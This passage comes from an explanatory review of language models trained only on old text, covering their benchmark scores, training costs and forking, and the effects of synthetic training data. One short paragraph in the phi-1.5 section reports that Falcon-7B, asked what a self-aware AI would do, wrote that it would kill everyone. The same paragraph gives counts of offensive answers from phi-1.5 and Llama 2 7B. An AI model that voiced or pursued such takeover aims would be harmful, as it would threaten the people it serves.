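Scale also does not explain the weak science scores very well. PIT-4B used about 16 times as much compute as PIT-1.5B, and scored 8 points higher on HellaSwag but only 5 points higher on each part of ARC. The choice of text seems to matter more for science questions. DatedGPT was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, while the PIT models were trained on general web pages. When Yan and colleagues trained PIT-4B and DatedGPT on the same instruction data, PIT-4B scored 66.6% on HellaSwag and DatedGPT 53.6%. On ARC-Challenge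 they were level, at 34.5% and 34.6%, although PIT-4B had used about 30 times as much compute.

This supports the talkie team's suspicion about subject matter. If choosing educational web pages can make up for that much compute on school science, training on the wrong mix of subjects can presumably waste a lot of compute.

PIT-4B can also serve as a rough second twin for talkie. By the formula above, it took about 2.5 × 10²² operations to train, slightly more than talkie, and its text also came from FineWeb. The two models score almost the same on both parts of ARC, but PIT-4B is 22 points ahead on HellaSwag. This gap fits poorly with Levine and colleagues' finding that talkie matches its twin on language understanding and trails it on knowledge. It may arise because PIT-4B is smaller than talkie and was trained on more text, or because HellaSwag tests familiarity with the everyday scenes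 that web pages describe more than it tests language. Either way, whether date-restricted models appear to match modern ones at "understanding" depends heavily on the choice of tests.

### What more compute could close

Current leading models are much larger than talkie. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in November 2026, has a trillion parameters and uses about 52 billion of them for each token, according to Gölge (2026), in *Machine Learns*. That is four times as many as talkie uses. The number of tokens Mistral Large 4 was trained on is not known, but if it matched Inkling's, the model would have taken roughly 700 times as much training compute as talkie.

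For recent cutoffs, more compute could close much of the performance gap between date-restricted and modern models. PIT-4B was trained on one trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, which took about 28,000 GPU-hours. A team with a bigger budget could train a much larger model on much more text, although less text is available for the earliest yearly cutoffs.

Models with old cutoffs will run out of text much sooner than modern ones. A common rule of thumb, which Kocur also follows, is that training uses compute most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. Talkie has exactly that ratio. If its builders collect the trillion tokens they hope for, the best model size under this rule would be about 50 billion parameters, and training it would take 15 times talkie's compute. That should improve the model considerably, but it is far less than 700 times.

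Beyond that point, builders can still improve the model by adding parameters or training on the same text again. In Kocur's experiments, adding parameters helped about twice as much as a second pass over the corpus. But these models were very small, and the benefit of repeating the text must run out eventually.

Better transcription would improve the existing text, and it requires new OCR software rather than a longer training run. Builders can also change the mix of subjects, for example by giving more weight to textbooks or journals, but they can't add kinds of text that nobody wrote in 1930. The web is full of worked solutions and computer code, and talkie can barely write code even after seeing examples.

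Date-restricted models are also weaker on historical subjects. When Underwood and colleagues had models write their own answers to knowledge questions based on texts from 1831–1930, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6% and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2%.

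## Why do some researchers avoid date-restricted models, and what do they use instead?

Some researchers avoid date-restricted models mainly because the models are weak. Researchers mostly want to learn about language models in general, such as whether they can forecast wars or discover physical laws. A model that answers 36% of the harder school science questions correctly may be a poor stand-in for a leading system, and a much better one would cost a great deal to train. Some researchers therefore use leading modern models, whose training data already covers what happened, and try to work around that.

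### What a weak model's failure shows

If a researcher gives a model with a 1904 cutoff the experimental puzzles behind special relativity and it writes nonsense, the reason could be that language models can't make discoveries of this kind, or that this particular model can't follow an argument in physics.

Bayes' rule shows how little such a failure may settle. Let A be the hypothesis that a leading model with the same cutoff would find the theory, and B the hypothesis that it would not. If the small model fails (F), then

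P(A | F) / P(B | F) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(F | A) / P(F | B)]

If the small model would fail 99% of the time under A and every time under B, its failure multiplies the odds of A over B by only 0.99, so the researcher has almost no reason to change their mind.

Researchers have described several problems with date-restricted models. Luo and colleagues say that standard tests make it hard to distinguish a historical model's reasoning limits from its unfamiliarity with modern language. Kelly, Schwab, Malamud and Xu, in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, call earlier date-restricted models "substantially smaller and weaker" than leading open ones. Merchant and Levy, in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, doubt that anyone could build a historical model as good as the leading models, even with enough money, because developers collected much of today's training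 text only recently.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could discover general relativity. In *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen writes that it remains to be seen whether anyone can ever run that test.

Findings about weak models may also fail to hold for strong ones. Research from 2024 suggested that language models were better at producing answers than at understanding them. But when Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models their own poor imitations of old writing next to the genuine passages in 2026, the models picked the genuine one 71% to 84% of the time. The researchers aren't sure whether reasoning models changed the balance or whether historical imitation is just easier to criticise than to produce. If reasoning models did change it, a result from talkie, which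 has had no reasoning training, could already be out of date.

### The cost, and forking one training run

Evans put the cost of a state-of-the-art vintage model at $200 million or more, and expected the next generation to cost more. He doesn't think this rules the idea out, because the sum is small next to all spending on science, and a company that already has the computers and expertise would pay less.

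He is also less worried than Merchant and Levy about missing text. The archive of 1990 has most of the scientific papers, statistics and encyclopedias. It mainly lacks the web pages and social media we have today, which may matter little for forecasting or invention. He does expect a gap in practical engineering knowledge, much of which nobody wrote down in 1800.

A long backtest needs a separate model for each of several cutoff dates, which multiplies the cost. Yan and colleagues could train twelve models from scratch because each was small. At Evans's price of $200 million per model, twelve would cost $2.4 billion.

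Evans's solution is to fork the training. A developer trains one model on text up to 2021, then makes two copies. One copy gets further passes over the same text, and the other gets text from 2022 to 2024. The developer runs the long first stage only once. The extra passes should make the comparison fairer, because otherwise the later model would have had more training. Evans expects forked models to be slightly worse, since the kind of text changes partway through.

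Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, compared repeatedly updating one model with training new models from scratch. They updated a 3-billion-parameter model on 114 collections of web pages, one after another, dated from May 2013 to July 2024. They also trained seven models from scratch, about one for every two years. The seven models took 1.16 trillion tokens in total and the updated model took 440 billion, so the seven needed 2.6 times as much computing. The updated model nearly matched them at predicting web pages kept out of training.

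Updating the model this way worked only when the researchers lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) from one collection to the next and mixed older pages into each update. Without the older pages, the model forgot much of what it had learned about earlier years. Including them doesn't violate a cutoff, since they all predate it, but it made the model worse on some fast-changing subjects, such as the programming library PyTorch.

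Li and colleagues also left out a standard quality filter because its developers had trained it on pages from every month. With such a filter, later text could influence which older pages stay in the corpus.

These results suggest that forking is practical for recent cutoffs. They are weaker evidence for a chain of models from 1900 to 1950, because language and subject matter would change much more across that chain than they did on the web in eleven years.

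### Working around what leading models know

Instead of using a date-restricted model, a researcher can test a leading model only on what happened after its own training cutoff. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) does this with CUSP, a benchmark of scientific advances. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, chose the right mechanism for an advance from four options 79.2% of the time. When it had to propose a solution in its own words, it scored 5.04 out of 10. Every model did about as well as chance at predicting whether an advance would happen, and the models also did poorly at predicting when.

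CUSP tests the kind of system that people want to know about, but only over the short period since that system's cutoff. It also slightly weakens the capability objection. If much stronger models do no better than chance at predicting whether an advance will happen, a small date-restricted model may fail the same kind of question for reasons other than its size.

Merchant and Levy's unlearning method instead uses two small models to replace a large model's score ℓ_P for each possible next token with

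ℓ_P + α (ℓ_q − ℓ_p)

Here ℓ_q is the score from the small model trained on material to keep, ℓ_p is the score from the one trained on material to forget, and α sets the strength of the correction. The correction lowers a token's score if the token is likely only under the "forget" model, and leaves the score unchanged if the token is equally likely under both small models.

When applied to company takeovers that Google's Gemma-3-27B had memorised, this method made the model recall significantly fewer of them, with almost no loss on the MMLU exam. The method works badly when the small models predict a different format from the large one, such as a ticker symbol where the large model writes a company's name. It also presumably can't suppress a fact that the small "forget" model never learned, so it is better suited to removing knowledge of a list of takeovers than of a century of history.

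Evans suggests having a date-restricted model delegate some of its reasoning or experiments to a modern one. The researcher then has to stop the modern model from passing later knowledge back.

### The Chronologic benchmark

Chronologic most directly compares date-restricted and leading models on historical material. Underwood and colleagues wrote 866 questions about the English-speaking world from 1831 to 1930 and took nearly all the correct answers word for word from 187 texts of the period. They avoided famous authors and looked for texts with less common perspectives, such as books published in Bombay and Tokyo and the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man.

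Each question comes with a description of its context, such as "an American encyclopedia published in 1897". The questions fall into three groups:

- In 359 questions, the model supplies a missing phrase or sentence.
- In 273, it writes a short passage or a line of dialogue to suit a given writer or character.
- In 234, it answers a question of knowledge or inference, or recognises that nobody at the time could have answered.

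Underwood and colleagues scored the models in two ways. The first, likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities a model gives to the genuine answer and to the wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model gave the genuine answer the highest probability. The last column is an overall Brier score, where lower is better.

| Model | Missing text (%) | Writing (%) | Knowledge and inference (%) | Brier score |
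|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 | 0.1574 |
| talkie-1930, conversational | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 | 0.1593 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on old text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 | 0.1601 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 | 0.1607 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, base | 12.6 | 8.0 | 37.1 | 0.1623 |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 | 0.1627 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 | 0.1628 |

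Talkie's base model leads in every column. Modern models can do worse than random guessing on the first two groups, because the answers are long enough that style largely determines how probable a model rates them. These models assign a higher probability to a fluent modern sentence than to what someone actually wrote in 1880.

In the second method, free generation, the models wrote their own answers. For 520 of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each answer with the genuine one and passed those it judged at least as good. When tested on answers of known quality, Sonnet made each kind of error less than 5% of the time.

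The other 346 questions, including all the writing tasks, needed finer judgment, so Claude Sonnet 5 compared each answer with the genuine and wrong answers, one pair at a time. A statistical model then turned the wins and losses into a score. Underwood and colleagues set the scale so that a typical genuine passage would get 90 out of 100. They tested no Anthropic models because the judge was itself an Anthropic model.

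The researchers measured date fidelity separately, using a small model trained to guess when a passage was written. A score of 100 means the answers fit their target dates as well as genuine passages do.

| Model | Missing text | Writing | Knowledge and inference | Date fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 54.4 |
| talkie-1930, conversational | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
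| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on old text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's recent models all score far above talkie on content. Some of talkie's failure has little to do with history. Its conversational version ranked the genuine missing text first 37.4% of the time but scored only 6.3 when it had to write the text itself. Underwood and colleagues think its post-training left it unable to follow such complicated instructions.

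The leading models don't seem to owe their success to having memorised the source books. Underwood and colleagues gave four modern models passages from 16 of the books with obscure or invented names removed, and the models restored none of the names in 240 attempts. The models did use the descriptions of context. When GPT-5.4 got the wrong description for each question, its writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

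No model is fully convincing. The best writing score is 71.7, compared with 90 for genuine passages, and the leading models tend to caricature the period. They use "thee" and "thou" where no one would have said them, and make female characters too pious. A detector trained to distinguish human prose from a language model's also flagged nearly all the models, including talkie. The exception was fine-tuned GPT-4.1. Because fine-tuning defeats the detector so easily, Underwood and colleagues advise giving this measure little weight.

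The gap between talkie and the leading models also looks larger in the writing scores than it would to a reader. Six people ranked pairs of answers, and from their choices Underwood and colleagues estimate that each 10-point difference in score makes a reader 5 percentage points more likely to prefer the higher-scoring model's answer. If that holds for large differences, readers would choose GPT-5.6's answer over that of talkie's conversational version about 69% of the time.

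An early cutoff also doesn't make a model respond consistently as if from one date. Talkie's conversational version sounds on average about 13 years too modern for the date in the question. Yet when Breen asked talkie 100 times what year it was, the median answer was around 1860.

### Adapting a modern model to old text

Some researchers compromise by continuing to train a modern model on old text. They hope to keep its general ability while changing its language.

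In *Adapting vs. Pre-Training Language Models for Historical Languages*, Manjavacas and Fonteyn adapted BERT, an early encoder from Google, with 3.9 billion words of English from 1473 to 1950. They compared it with MacBERTh, a model of the same design that they had trained from scratch on the same text. They expected two problems with adaptation. BERT's vocabulary suits modern spelling, so it may split an old form such as "remembring" into unhelpful pieces. The adapted model may also assign modern meanings to old words.

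MacBERTh did better on most tasks. In letters from 1450 to 1700, it was the best at labelling each word's part of speech, especially with few labelled examples, though overall accuracy differed by only about two percentage points. TuringBERT, which other researchers had adapted from BERT with text from 1760 to 1900, caught up with MacBERTh when it had more examples. It also did better than Manjavacas and Fonteyn's own adapted model, even though the text used to adapt it didn't cover the period of the letters. The way researchers adapt a model therefore seems to matter too.

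Verkijk, Vossen and Sommerauer reached a similar view in *Language Models Lack Temporal Generalization and Bigger is Not Better*, using Early Modern Dutch archives. They fine-tuned six existing encoders a total of 450 times to detect events, and used an encoder trained on the archives as the upper bound.

These results don't apply well to the largest models. MacBERTh's corpus was slightly larger than BERT's 3.3 billion words, so training it from scratch didn't mean using less text. A leading model today may have been trained on more than a hundred times as much text as talkie.

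The first evidence from newer models still supported training on old text. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that showing a modern model examples of period prose did not make it write in period style. Fine-tuning produced text that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. The researchers tentatively concluded that pretraining on period prose might be necessary.

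Chronologic weakens that conclusion, at least for style. Underwood and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B further on 119 volumes from 1875 to 1924 (14.6 million tokens, about 1/18,000 of talkie's training data). Qwen's likelihood score on missing text rose from 8.6% to 36.2%, close to talkie's 39.5%. Its writing score rose much less, from 9.5% to 14.9%, and its knowledge score fell slightly.

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 340 examples brought its date fidelity almost to 100 and improved its writing, but its score on missing text fell from 65.6 to 38.9. Training on a little old text can thus change how a model writes at very low cost, but it sometimes weakens other abilities. It does not remove the model's knowledge of later history.

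### When hidden modern knowledge matters

Modern knowledge does no harm in imitating period writing if it stays out of the text, and it can even help. One Chronologic question asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, as a radio textbook of 1924 would explain it. The correct response is that there isn't enough information, because such antennas did not exist until the 1940s. Knowledge of that date gives a model a good reason to decline.

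Sometimes a model's knowledge of later events does show in its answer. In another question, GPT-4o had to say, as an American army engineer in 1861, whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones. It answered that both would remain in use "until rifled technology matures further". The answer scored 0.16 out of 1, probably because it stated the outcome with too much certainty. An expert reader can spot this kind of mistake and reject the answer.

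Readers can't tell whether a forecast of 80% comes from evidence or from the model's memory of what happened, and instructions to forget later events don't reliably work. Invention has the same problem, because a modern model that appears to derive relativity from the physics of 1904 was trained on many copies of the derivation. For both uses, researchers need a model whose training data doesn't include the outcome.

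Some historical research also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to text. Underwood and colleagues imagine measuring how probable each piece of advice in a 1910 conduct book would be in another decade, country or genre. A modern model that can write one plausible answer after long reasoning is of little use for this. Talkie is closer to what they need, but they don't think any model is good enough yet.

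Even a much stronger date-restricted model would be limited by its sources. In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, Poibeau (2026) argues that such models represent surviving archives, shaped by literacy, genre and preservation, and do not simulate past minds or populations. He distinguishes claims about texts, discourse and populations, and warns against overinterpreting the models. For example, a model may be good evidence of how authors wrote about marriage in 1850 without showing what most people thought of it.

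### Replies to the capability objection

Researchers can check whether a model is too small for a test by giving the test to its modern twin. On Chronologic's likelihood scoring, talkie scored higher than its twin in all three groups of questions, a difference that must come from their training text. If both models fail a reasoning problem whose prompt contains all the necessary facts, the problem was probably too hard for models of that size, and talkie's failure isn't evidence about the effect of its cutoff. A twin is less useful for testing famous discoveries, because its training text may include the answer.

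Another reply is to test models of several sizes. Levine and colleagues have trained pairs of date-restricted and modern models at different sizes and plan to measure how forecasting improves as models grow. If a skill improves steadily with size, one small model's failure is weak evidence about large models, but a skill that stays flat over a wide range of sizes is better evidence of a real limit.

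Trends across increasingly large base models may still miss improvements that come from new training methods. The writing score on Chronologic rose by 46 points from GPT-4o in 2024 to GPT-5.6 in 2026, and Underwood and colleagues suspect that this was a side effect of training models to reason. Testing only base models would not have revealed the gain.

The objection also applies only to failures. The small model in the relativity example has a 1% chance of success if a leading model would succeed. Assuming that it could otherwise succeed only if a description of the theory had leaked into its corpus, and that the chance of such a leak is 1 in 10,000, a success multiplies the odds that a leading model would succeed by about 100, whereas a failure barely changes them. If the chance of a leak is 1 in 100, a success only doubles the odds. A small model's success can therefore be strong evidence,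 provided that its builders have kept later text out very thoroughly.

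## How well do models trained mainly on synthetic text perform?

Archives limit how much text a date-restricted model can learn from, so its builder may want a language model to write more. Developers of modern models already do this on a large scale. Hugging Face writes in *The synthetic data playbook* (2026) that the latest models train on trillions of synthetic tokens, about as many as they take from unaltered text. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works therefore concerns modern text written by models trained on the web.

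Models trained mainly on synthetic text usually do well for their size on school science and arithmetic, but less well on everyday situations and little-known facts. In most controlled comparisons, training on a mixture of synthetic and human text works better than training on synthetic text alone.

### How developers make synthetic text

To rephrase a document, a developer asks a language model to rewrite it in another form, such as a Wikipedia-style article, a tutorial, a table or a summary, and adds the output to the training corpus. The facts should stay the same.

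To make question-and-answer text, the model also starts from a document, but it turns the contents into questions and replies. A page about bicycle repair might become an exchange about how to find a puncture. The web contains little text of this kind. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), a paper from the data company DatologyAI, reports that GPT-4o classed fewer than 3% of 10,000 web documents as conversational.

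To produce textbook-style text, a developer gives a model a topic and perhaps an intended reader, and the model writes a lesson from what it learned in its own training, without a source document. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) took keywords from web pages and had a 7-billion-parameter model write multi-chapter textbooks about them, often with exercises.

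A reasoning trace is the written working between a question and its answer. People rarely publish this working in full, so developers generate it with language models. The French company Pleias describes one method in *SYNTH* (2025). The model writing the trace receives extra information, such as the final answer to a maths problem, but writes out the steps as if it had not been given the answer. These traces are then used to train a model to work towards an answer in steps instead of stating one immediately.

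Rephrased and question-and-answer text takes most of its facts from the source document, while textbook-style text takes its facts and errors from the model that writes it. This would matter a great deal if a modern model were writing text for a historical corpus.

### phi-1.5 and Cosmo-1B

Microsoft's phi models made the textbook method well known. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a small programming model, on 6 billion tokens of carefully filtered web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved about half the problems on the first attempt in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs.

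Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) then tried the same approach on common sense and general knowledge in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*. They chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text on subjects such as science, daily activities and how people think. Adding phi-1's data brought the corpus to roughly 30 billion tokens, of which only 6 billion, all code, were written by humans. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter phi-1.5 on 150 billion tokens, about five passes through the corpus.

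They also trained two models of the same design for comparison, one only on filtered web text and code, and the other on about 40% web text, 20% code and 40% synthetic text. GSM8K in the table is a set of school maths problems, which phi-1.5 solved by writing short programs.

| Test | phi-1.5, mostly synthetic (%) | Web only (%) | Mixture (%) | Llama 2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 75.6 | 66.6 | 76.1 | 76.3 |
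| ARC-Challenge | 44.4 | 32.9 | 44.9 | 43.4 |
| HellaSwag | 47.6 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 57.1 |
| MMLU | 37.6 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 45.3 |
| GSM8K | 40.2 | under 3 | 44.6 | 14.6 |
| HumanEval | 34.1 | 17.2 | 41.4 | 12.8 |

Li and colleagues concluded that phi-1.5 performs about as well on language tasks as models five times its size. That holds for school science, and phi-1.5 does much better than Llama 2 7B in maths and programming. On HellaSwag, however, the synthetic text brought no gain over web text, and Llama 2 7B is well ahead on both HellaSwag and MMLU. The model trained on a mixture of synthetic and web text scores slightly higher than phi-1.5 on every test in the table, but it also had twice as much training, so the web text may not be the reason.

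A synthetic corpus also leaves things out, and this changes how a model behaves. Li and colleagues had several models continue a sentence about what an AI would do first after becoming self-aware. Falcon-7B, trained on web text, wrote that it would try to kill everyone, as AIs do in many science-fiction stories. phi-1.5 wrote that it would try to understand the motives behind its instructions, then began explaining theory of mind. On 86 prompts designed to draw out offensive answers, phi-1.5 failed 34 and Llama 2 7B failed 54, by the researchers' own grading.

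The technology blogger Sean Goedecke looked up how people had received each phi model. He found that every one had impressive benchmark scores and was met with enthusiasm, but then performed much worse in use. He was interpreting other people's reactions rather than running an experiment. His explanation, that developers who generate most of their training text can easily aim it at particular tasks, is plausible.

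Hugging Face built an open counterpart, Cosmopedia, by having Mixtral 8x7B, an openly available model, write 25 billion tokens of textbooks, blog posts and stories. Hugging Face's *cosmo-1b* describes the resulting 1.8-billion-parameter model, Cosmo-1B. The company trained it on Cosmopedia plus 5 billion tokens of non-synthetic text, mostly code and mathematics, and went through the combined 30 billion tokens six times.

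Cosmo-1B beat TinyLlama, a slightly smaller model, on both parts of ARC, MMLU and another science test. It matched Qwen-1.5-1B on two tests but did worse than phi-1.5. Hugging Face suggests that Microsoft may have used a better writing model, covered more topics or written better prompts. Two teams with similar plans and similar amounts of text got noticeably different models, so a figure such as "25 billion synthetic tokens" is a poor measure of how useful the text is.

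### SYNTH, Baguettotron and Monad

All of the text in SYNTH, a training corpus from Pleias, is synthetic. Pleias started from 50,000 "vital articles", which Wikipedia's contributors chose as topics every encyclopedia should cover, and added material on specialised subjects such as physics and law. It expanded these into questions to answer from memory, questions with up to ten sources attached, editing tasks, conversations, and stories with constraints such as avoiding the letter "e". For arithmetic, it took 3,000 formal exercises and varied the numbers. The corpus contains no code, and about a fifth of it is multilingual.

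Pleias fine-tuned smaller models for particular steps and linked them together, rather than simply prompting one large model. It also discarded reasoning traces that failed a check, and found that this generally improved the trained model even though it left less text to train on.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives SYNTH's size as 80 billion tokens. That is up to 1.6 million tokens per article, so most of the corpus must restate and use a fairly small set of facts.

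Pleias trained two models on SYNTH. Baguettotron has 321 million parameters and Monad has 56 million, less than half as many as the smallest GPT-2. Both have unusually many layers (80 and 64, respectively) because Pleias found that adding layers kept improving the results. The final training runs used less than 1,000 hours of H100 AI chip time, out of 20,000 for the whole project.

Pleias used three tests for its main comparisons: MMLU, GSM8K and HotPotQA, which tests finding and combining facts from several passages. Pleias reports in *Baguettotron* that its model of the same name comes close to a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and clearly beats a Gemma model of about its own size. Monad only scores above chance on the three tests, but even this is notable for such a small model, since the much larger DatedGPT models score at chance on MMLU. Baguettotron was already above chance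 on MMLU within two hours of training.

The article on SYNTH calls Baguettotron "best in class", which is true only among models of about its size and on tests without code. Pleias also designed the corpus with such tests in mind. The article says MMLU and GSM8K ultimately come from collections of school exercises, and presents SYNTH as training for the same knowledge and skills.

Another team, Niklaus and colleagues, got a much less favourable result. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter design for 21 billion tokens on each of several corpora and averaged the results of twelve tests. Random guessing seems to score near zero on their scale.

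| Corpus | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | filtered web text | 13.8 |
| Nemotron-HQ-Synth | rephrased web text | 13.5 |
| FineWeb, high-quality part | filtered web text | 11.8 |
| Cosmopedia | textbook-style text | 10.3 |
| SYNTH | Wikipedia-based exercises and reasoning traces | 10.0 |
| FineWeb, low-quality part | web text | 8.8 |

SYNTH and Cosmopedia both did worse than good web text and only a little better than poor web text. The test was probably too harsh on SYNTH, because it compared the probabilities of short answers without letting the model reason first, and models trained on SYNTH learn to reason before answering. Pleias itself found that Baguettotron does much worse on most tasks without its reasoning traces, especially at recalling facts. The tests were also all in English. A fairer comparison would train models of equal size on SYNTH and on DCLM and let each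 answer the way it was trained to.

### Kang and colleagues' mixtures

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models under one protocol to measure how much synthetic text helps, because finished models usually differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text came from Common Crawl, without quality filtering. Mistral-7B, a small open model, produced three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rephrased in an encyclopedic style, web pages turned into questions and answers, and new textbooks. Each kind made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the corpus, and web text made up the rest.

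They measured the loss on text held out from training, which came from Wikipedia and 14 other English sources. To predict the loss of larger training runs, they fitted this formula to each mixture:

L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

L is the average loss per token, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the training text grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and unlimited text.

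For models with 1 billion parameters, the researchers fitted a version with only the D term to runs of up to 100 billion tokens. This version predicted the loss at 200 billion tokens with an average error of 0.41%. They used the fitted curves to estimate results for up to 8 trillion tokens. The table compares each mixture with web text alone.

| Synthetic text | 100% synthetic | 67% synthetic | 33% synthetic |
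|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased, encyclopedic style | no clear advantage | better | better |
| Questions and answers | no clear advantage | better | better |
| Textbooks | clearly worse | worse | better after about 20 billion tokens |

No type of purely synthetic text clearly outperformed web text as training data, and mixing in web text improved results for every type. The proportion of synthetic text in the mix made little difference when that text was rephrased web text, but synthetic textbooks helped or hurt depending on their proportion.

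Kang and colleagues report that a mixture with one-third rephrased text reached the same loss as web text 5 to 10 times faster when the training budget was large. The formula shows how a small difference in loss can produce such a big speed-up. For a model of fixed size, the number of tokens needed to reach a target loss L* is

D = [B / (L* − E)]^(1/β)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that E is 2.00 for web text and 1.95 for the mixture, with β = 0.3 and the same B for both. To reach a loss of 2.50, a model needs about 1.4 times as many tokens of web text as of the mixture. To reach 2.10, it needs 3.9 times as many, because 2.10 is close to the lowest loss possible with web text. A large speed-up at a large budget can therefore occur even when the two models are nearly equal in quality.

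Synthetic text looked less useful for larger models. With the training budget fixed at 50 billion tokens, the researchers fitted a curve to results from models of up to 2 billion parameters, checked it at 3 billion and extrapolated it to 400 billion. In this projection, large models trained only on rephrased text do worse than those trained on web text, and the advantage of making a third of the training text synthetic textbooks shrinks as models grow.

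In about 400 further runs, the researchers searched for the best proportion of synthetic text. For encyclopedic rephrasing, it was about 30% across model sizes and budgets. For questions and answers, it fell from around 50% towards 30% as models and budgets grew. Small training runs did best with less than 5% textbooks. The 30% figure is approximate because the researchers tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between.

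The choice of unfiltered web text probably makes the synthetic mixtures look better by comparison. Rewriting a messy page in clear English partly cleans it, and selecting better pages gives some of the same benefit. In the comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, low-quality and high-quality web text differed by 3 points without any rewriting.

### Rephrasing on a larger scale

DatologyAI tested larger training runs with BeyondWeb, its method for rewriting good web pages in several formats and styles. The company sells data curation, so it has a financial interest in the result. It trained on a mix of 40% synthetic text and 60% RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus, and averaged the scores from 14 tests.

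| Training text | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens (%) | 3 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens (%) | 8 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama alone | 50.7 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| with Cosmopedia | 52.2 | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| with Nemotron-Synth | 54.3 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| with BeyondWeb | 57.4 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

After 23 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with BeyondWeb matched the final score that the RedPajama model reached after 180 billion. Part of this advantage comes from BeyondWeb rewriting pages selected for quality, while the RedPajama model learned from ordinary ones.

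A smaller experiment by DatologyAI controls for this. A model trained twice on 10 billion tokens of good web text averaged 45.5%, while one trained once on the same text plus a rephrased version of it averaged 49.2%. Rephrasing can therefore help even when it adds no new documents. The company also found that very plain summaries of web pages (46.7%) worked almost as well as Cosmopedia (47.1%), which suggests that textbook-style text helps largely by packing information into fewer words.

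Niklaus and colleagues compared many ways of rephrasing the high-quality part of FineWeb. They had a 1-billion-parameter model turn each page into a maths problem with a worked solution, a table with a question about it, an FAQ, or a tutorial.

| Format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
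| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

All these corpora beat the web text they came from, which scored 11.8, but without any web text, only the maths problems beat DCLM, at 13.8. Every synthetic share the researchers tested, from 10% to 90%, beat DCLM, and the best results came at 60% to 80%.

This result is compatible with Kang and colleagues' 30% because the two teams measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary documents, which favours a corpus that resembles them. A corpus full of questions, worked solutions and tables has the advantage on the test questions that Niklaus and colleagues used. The right proportion therefore depends on the purpose, and a researcher who wants a model to answer exam questions can use more synthetic text than one who wants to measure how surprising real documents are.

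Rephrasing may also bring less to larger models. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, modified the scaling formula to compare paraphrased tokens with fresh ones:

L = E + A / N^α + B / (D + ηD′)^β

D is now the amount of fresh text and D′ the amount of paraphrased text. The factor η is the value of a paraphrased token relative to a fresh one, from 0 (useless) to 1 (equally valuable). It falls as paraphrases accumulate, so paraphrasing a corpus can add only a limited amount of value.

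Qin and colleagues estimated this limit from models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. With 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their constants imply that paraphrases are worth at most about 18 times the original corpus to a model with 50 million parameters, but only 0.7 times to one with 600 million. Repeating the original text is the better choice for the larger model, since it is worth up to about four times the corpus. Extrapolating the formula to 7 billion parameters gives paraphrases a value of about 3% of the corpus.

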